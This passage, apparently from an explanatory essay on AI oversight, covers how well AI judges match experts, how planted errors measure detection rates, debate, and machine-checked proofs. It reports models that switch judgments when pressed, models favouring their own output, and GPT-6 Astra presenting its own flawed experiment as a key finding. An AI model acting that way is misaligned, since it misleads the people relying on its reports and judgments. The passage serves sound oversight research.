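The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three versions of the instruction, and Qwen3-Omni's from 0.13 to 0.31. Reporting only the best result from several wordings could make a poor judge seem adequate.

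For comparison, one expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the others. This fell to 0.25 among clips from the same generator, so the experts agreed much more about which generators were good than about which of a generator's clips were good. The judges did better on a second set of songs, where Qwen3-Omni reached 0.67 and the order of the other four changed. All five judges are small enough to run on one workstation, and larger commercial models may do better. The study contains no planted errors, so it can't show whether any of the judges would detect a wrong note.

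AI judges can also change their judgments under pressure. In one part of the choice-blindness study, Wu told each of 15 language models that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and pressed it to switch, the typical model did so 91% of the time. These models are now old, but a model with this weakness would be a poor judge for a debate, since the more insistent side could win.

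### Models that prefer their own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, with people grading the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment. Each model had one attempt and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score is the share of rubric items an output meets, and that only a score of 100% would justify handing the task over to a model.

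In one case they found, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but didn't let them write enough to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up would probably have believed it, but a researcher who looked at the setup could see what had gone wrong.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so people grading by hand could notice weaknesses that the index doesn't measure. The test is narrow, though, because it uses only a handful of tasks from one organization, and some of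 the standards, such as how a chart should look, partly reflect that organization's own taste.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. One possible reason is that a model can't detect a mistake it would have made itself. A judge from another developer might detect more, but models trained on much the same text could still miss the same mistakes. Developers can check by planting errors in both models' outputs and in human work, then comparing how many the judge finds in each.

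### What "no errors found" means at a 60% detection rate

Critique, debate and AI judging can all turn up no errors in an output. As in tests of codecs that seem perfect, this result means little unless the same judges also found planted errors of similar difficulty.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. A team of judges, with whatever help they like, reviews 1,000 of its answers, and the hospital mixes in another 100 with planted errors. The judges catch 60 of those 100 and find nothing wrong with the 1,000 ordinary answers. How many errors could the ordinary answers still contain?

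Each real error has a 40% chance of escaping, if it is as hard to find as the planted ones. The chance that several all escape is 0.4 multiplied by itself once for each error. Here it is next to the chance for a team that finds only 5% of planted errors:

| Real errors in the 1,000 answers | Chance that judges who detect 60% find none | Chance that judges who detect 5% find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% |
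| 3 | 6% | 86% |
| 5 | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 36% |

If the better team finds no errors, that is good evidence that the answers contain no more than about three. The other team could easily find none in answers that contain 20.

If the better team instead finds 12 real errors, the best estimate of the total is 12 / 0.6, or 20, so eight probably remain. The detection rate is uncertain, though. If the team found 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 50% and 69%, which puts the total between 17 and 24. If the hospital had planted only ten errors and the team had found six, the plausible range would be 14 to 39. The real range is wider in both cases, because chance also affects how many real errors the team finds.

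Judges who find 60% of planted errors on average may still miss every error of one kind. For example, 60 of the planted errors might be wrong doses, and the other 40 might be missing warnings about medicines that people shouldn't combine. If the judges found every wrong dose but none of the missing warnings, their clean report is strong evidence about doses but no evidence about warnings. The chatbot could have left out 50 warnings, and the calculation in the table would be badly wrong because it assumes that judges find or miss each error independently of the others.

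Adding judges helps only if they miss different errors. Three judges who each find 60% of errors independently will together find 94%, but if all three miss the same 40%, they will still find only 60%. The hospital can check this by comparing which planted errors each judge missed.

### Errors nobody planted

Planted errors are ones someone thought a model might make, and the model's own errors may be different. Training makes this problem worse because the model learns to avoid errors that raters notice and penalize, so those that remain are disproportionately ones raters miss. The hospital's judges might find 60% of the errors a pharmacist thought of but only 20% of the chatbot's own. The 12 errors they found would then imply a total of about 60, not the 20 estimated from the 60% rate.

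Developers can make planted errors more realistic by reusing real model mistakes that someone discovered later, perhaps because a patient complained. But they can't reuse mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Judges are harder to evaluate when a model is better than every expert. The developer can still change a number in the model's answer and see whether judges notice. But measuring false alarms also requires answers known to be correct, and no one can certify them. When a judge objects to an unaltered answer, the judge may be mistaken or may have found a real error that every expert missed. Without a false-alarm rate, the developer can't calculate d′ and may be unable to distinguish an excellent judge from one that simply objects often.

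Cotra proposes developing the methods while experts can still grade them. If the same kind of help works in several fields, and for people of very different ability, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. That is plausible for a small improvement but much less certain for a large one, because the judge has to rely more on the help and can check less of it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the model under supervision got stronger.

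Listening tests face a similar limit as codecs improve, but engineers still have the original recording. They could compare it with the compressed version by computer even if nobody could hear the difference.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to having something like that original recording. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so experts don't have to vote on whether the proof is correct. The check works even when the proof is far too long for anyone to follow, and it doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it.

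Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts a list of patients by age, and writes the requirement as "the output is in order of age". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order, so the company could get a valid proof for a useless program. The company also needed to require that the output contain exactly the same patients as the input.

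Reading the statement is usually much easier than reading the proof, so it is a good use of a few experts' time. The experts can also test the statement as they would test a rater, by writing obviously wrong programs and checking whether any of them satisfies it. This test would have exposed the empty list immediately.

Most of what people ask of models can't be stated formally enough to prove. A company can prove that a program sorts a list, but not that an answer about a feverish child is kind or that a novel is worth reading. A computer can check the arithmetic in a drug dose, such as 12 times 15 being 180, but a proof can't establish that 15 milligrams per kilogram is safe, because that knowledge came from patients.
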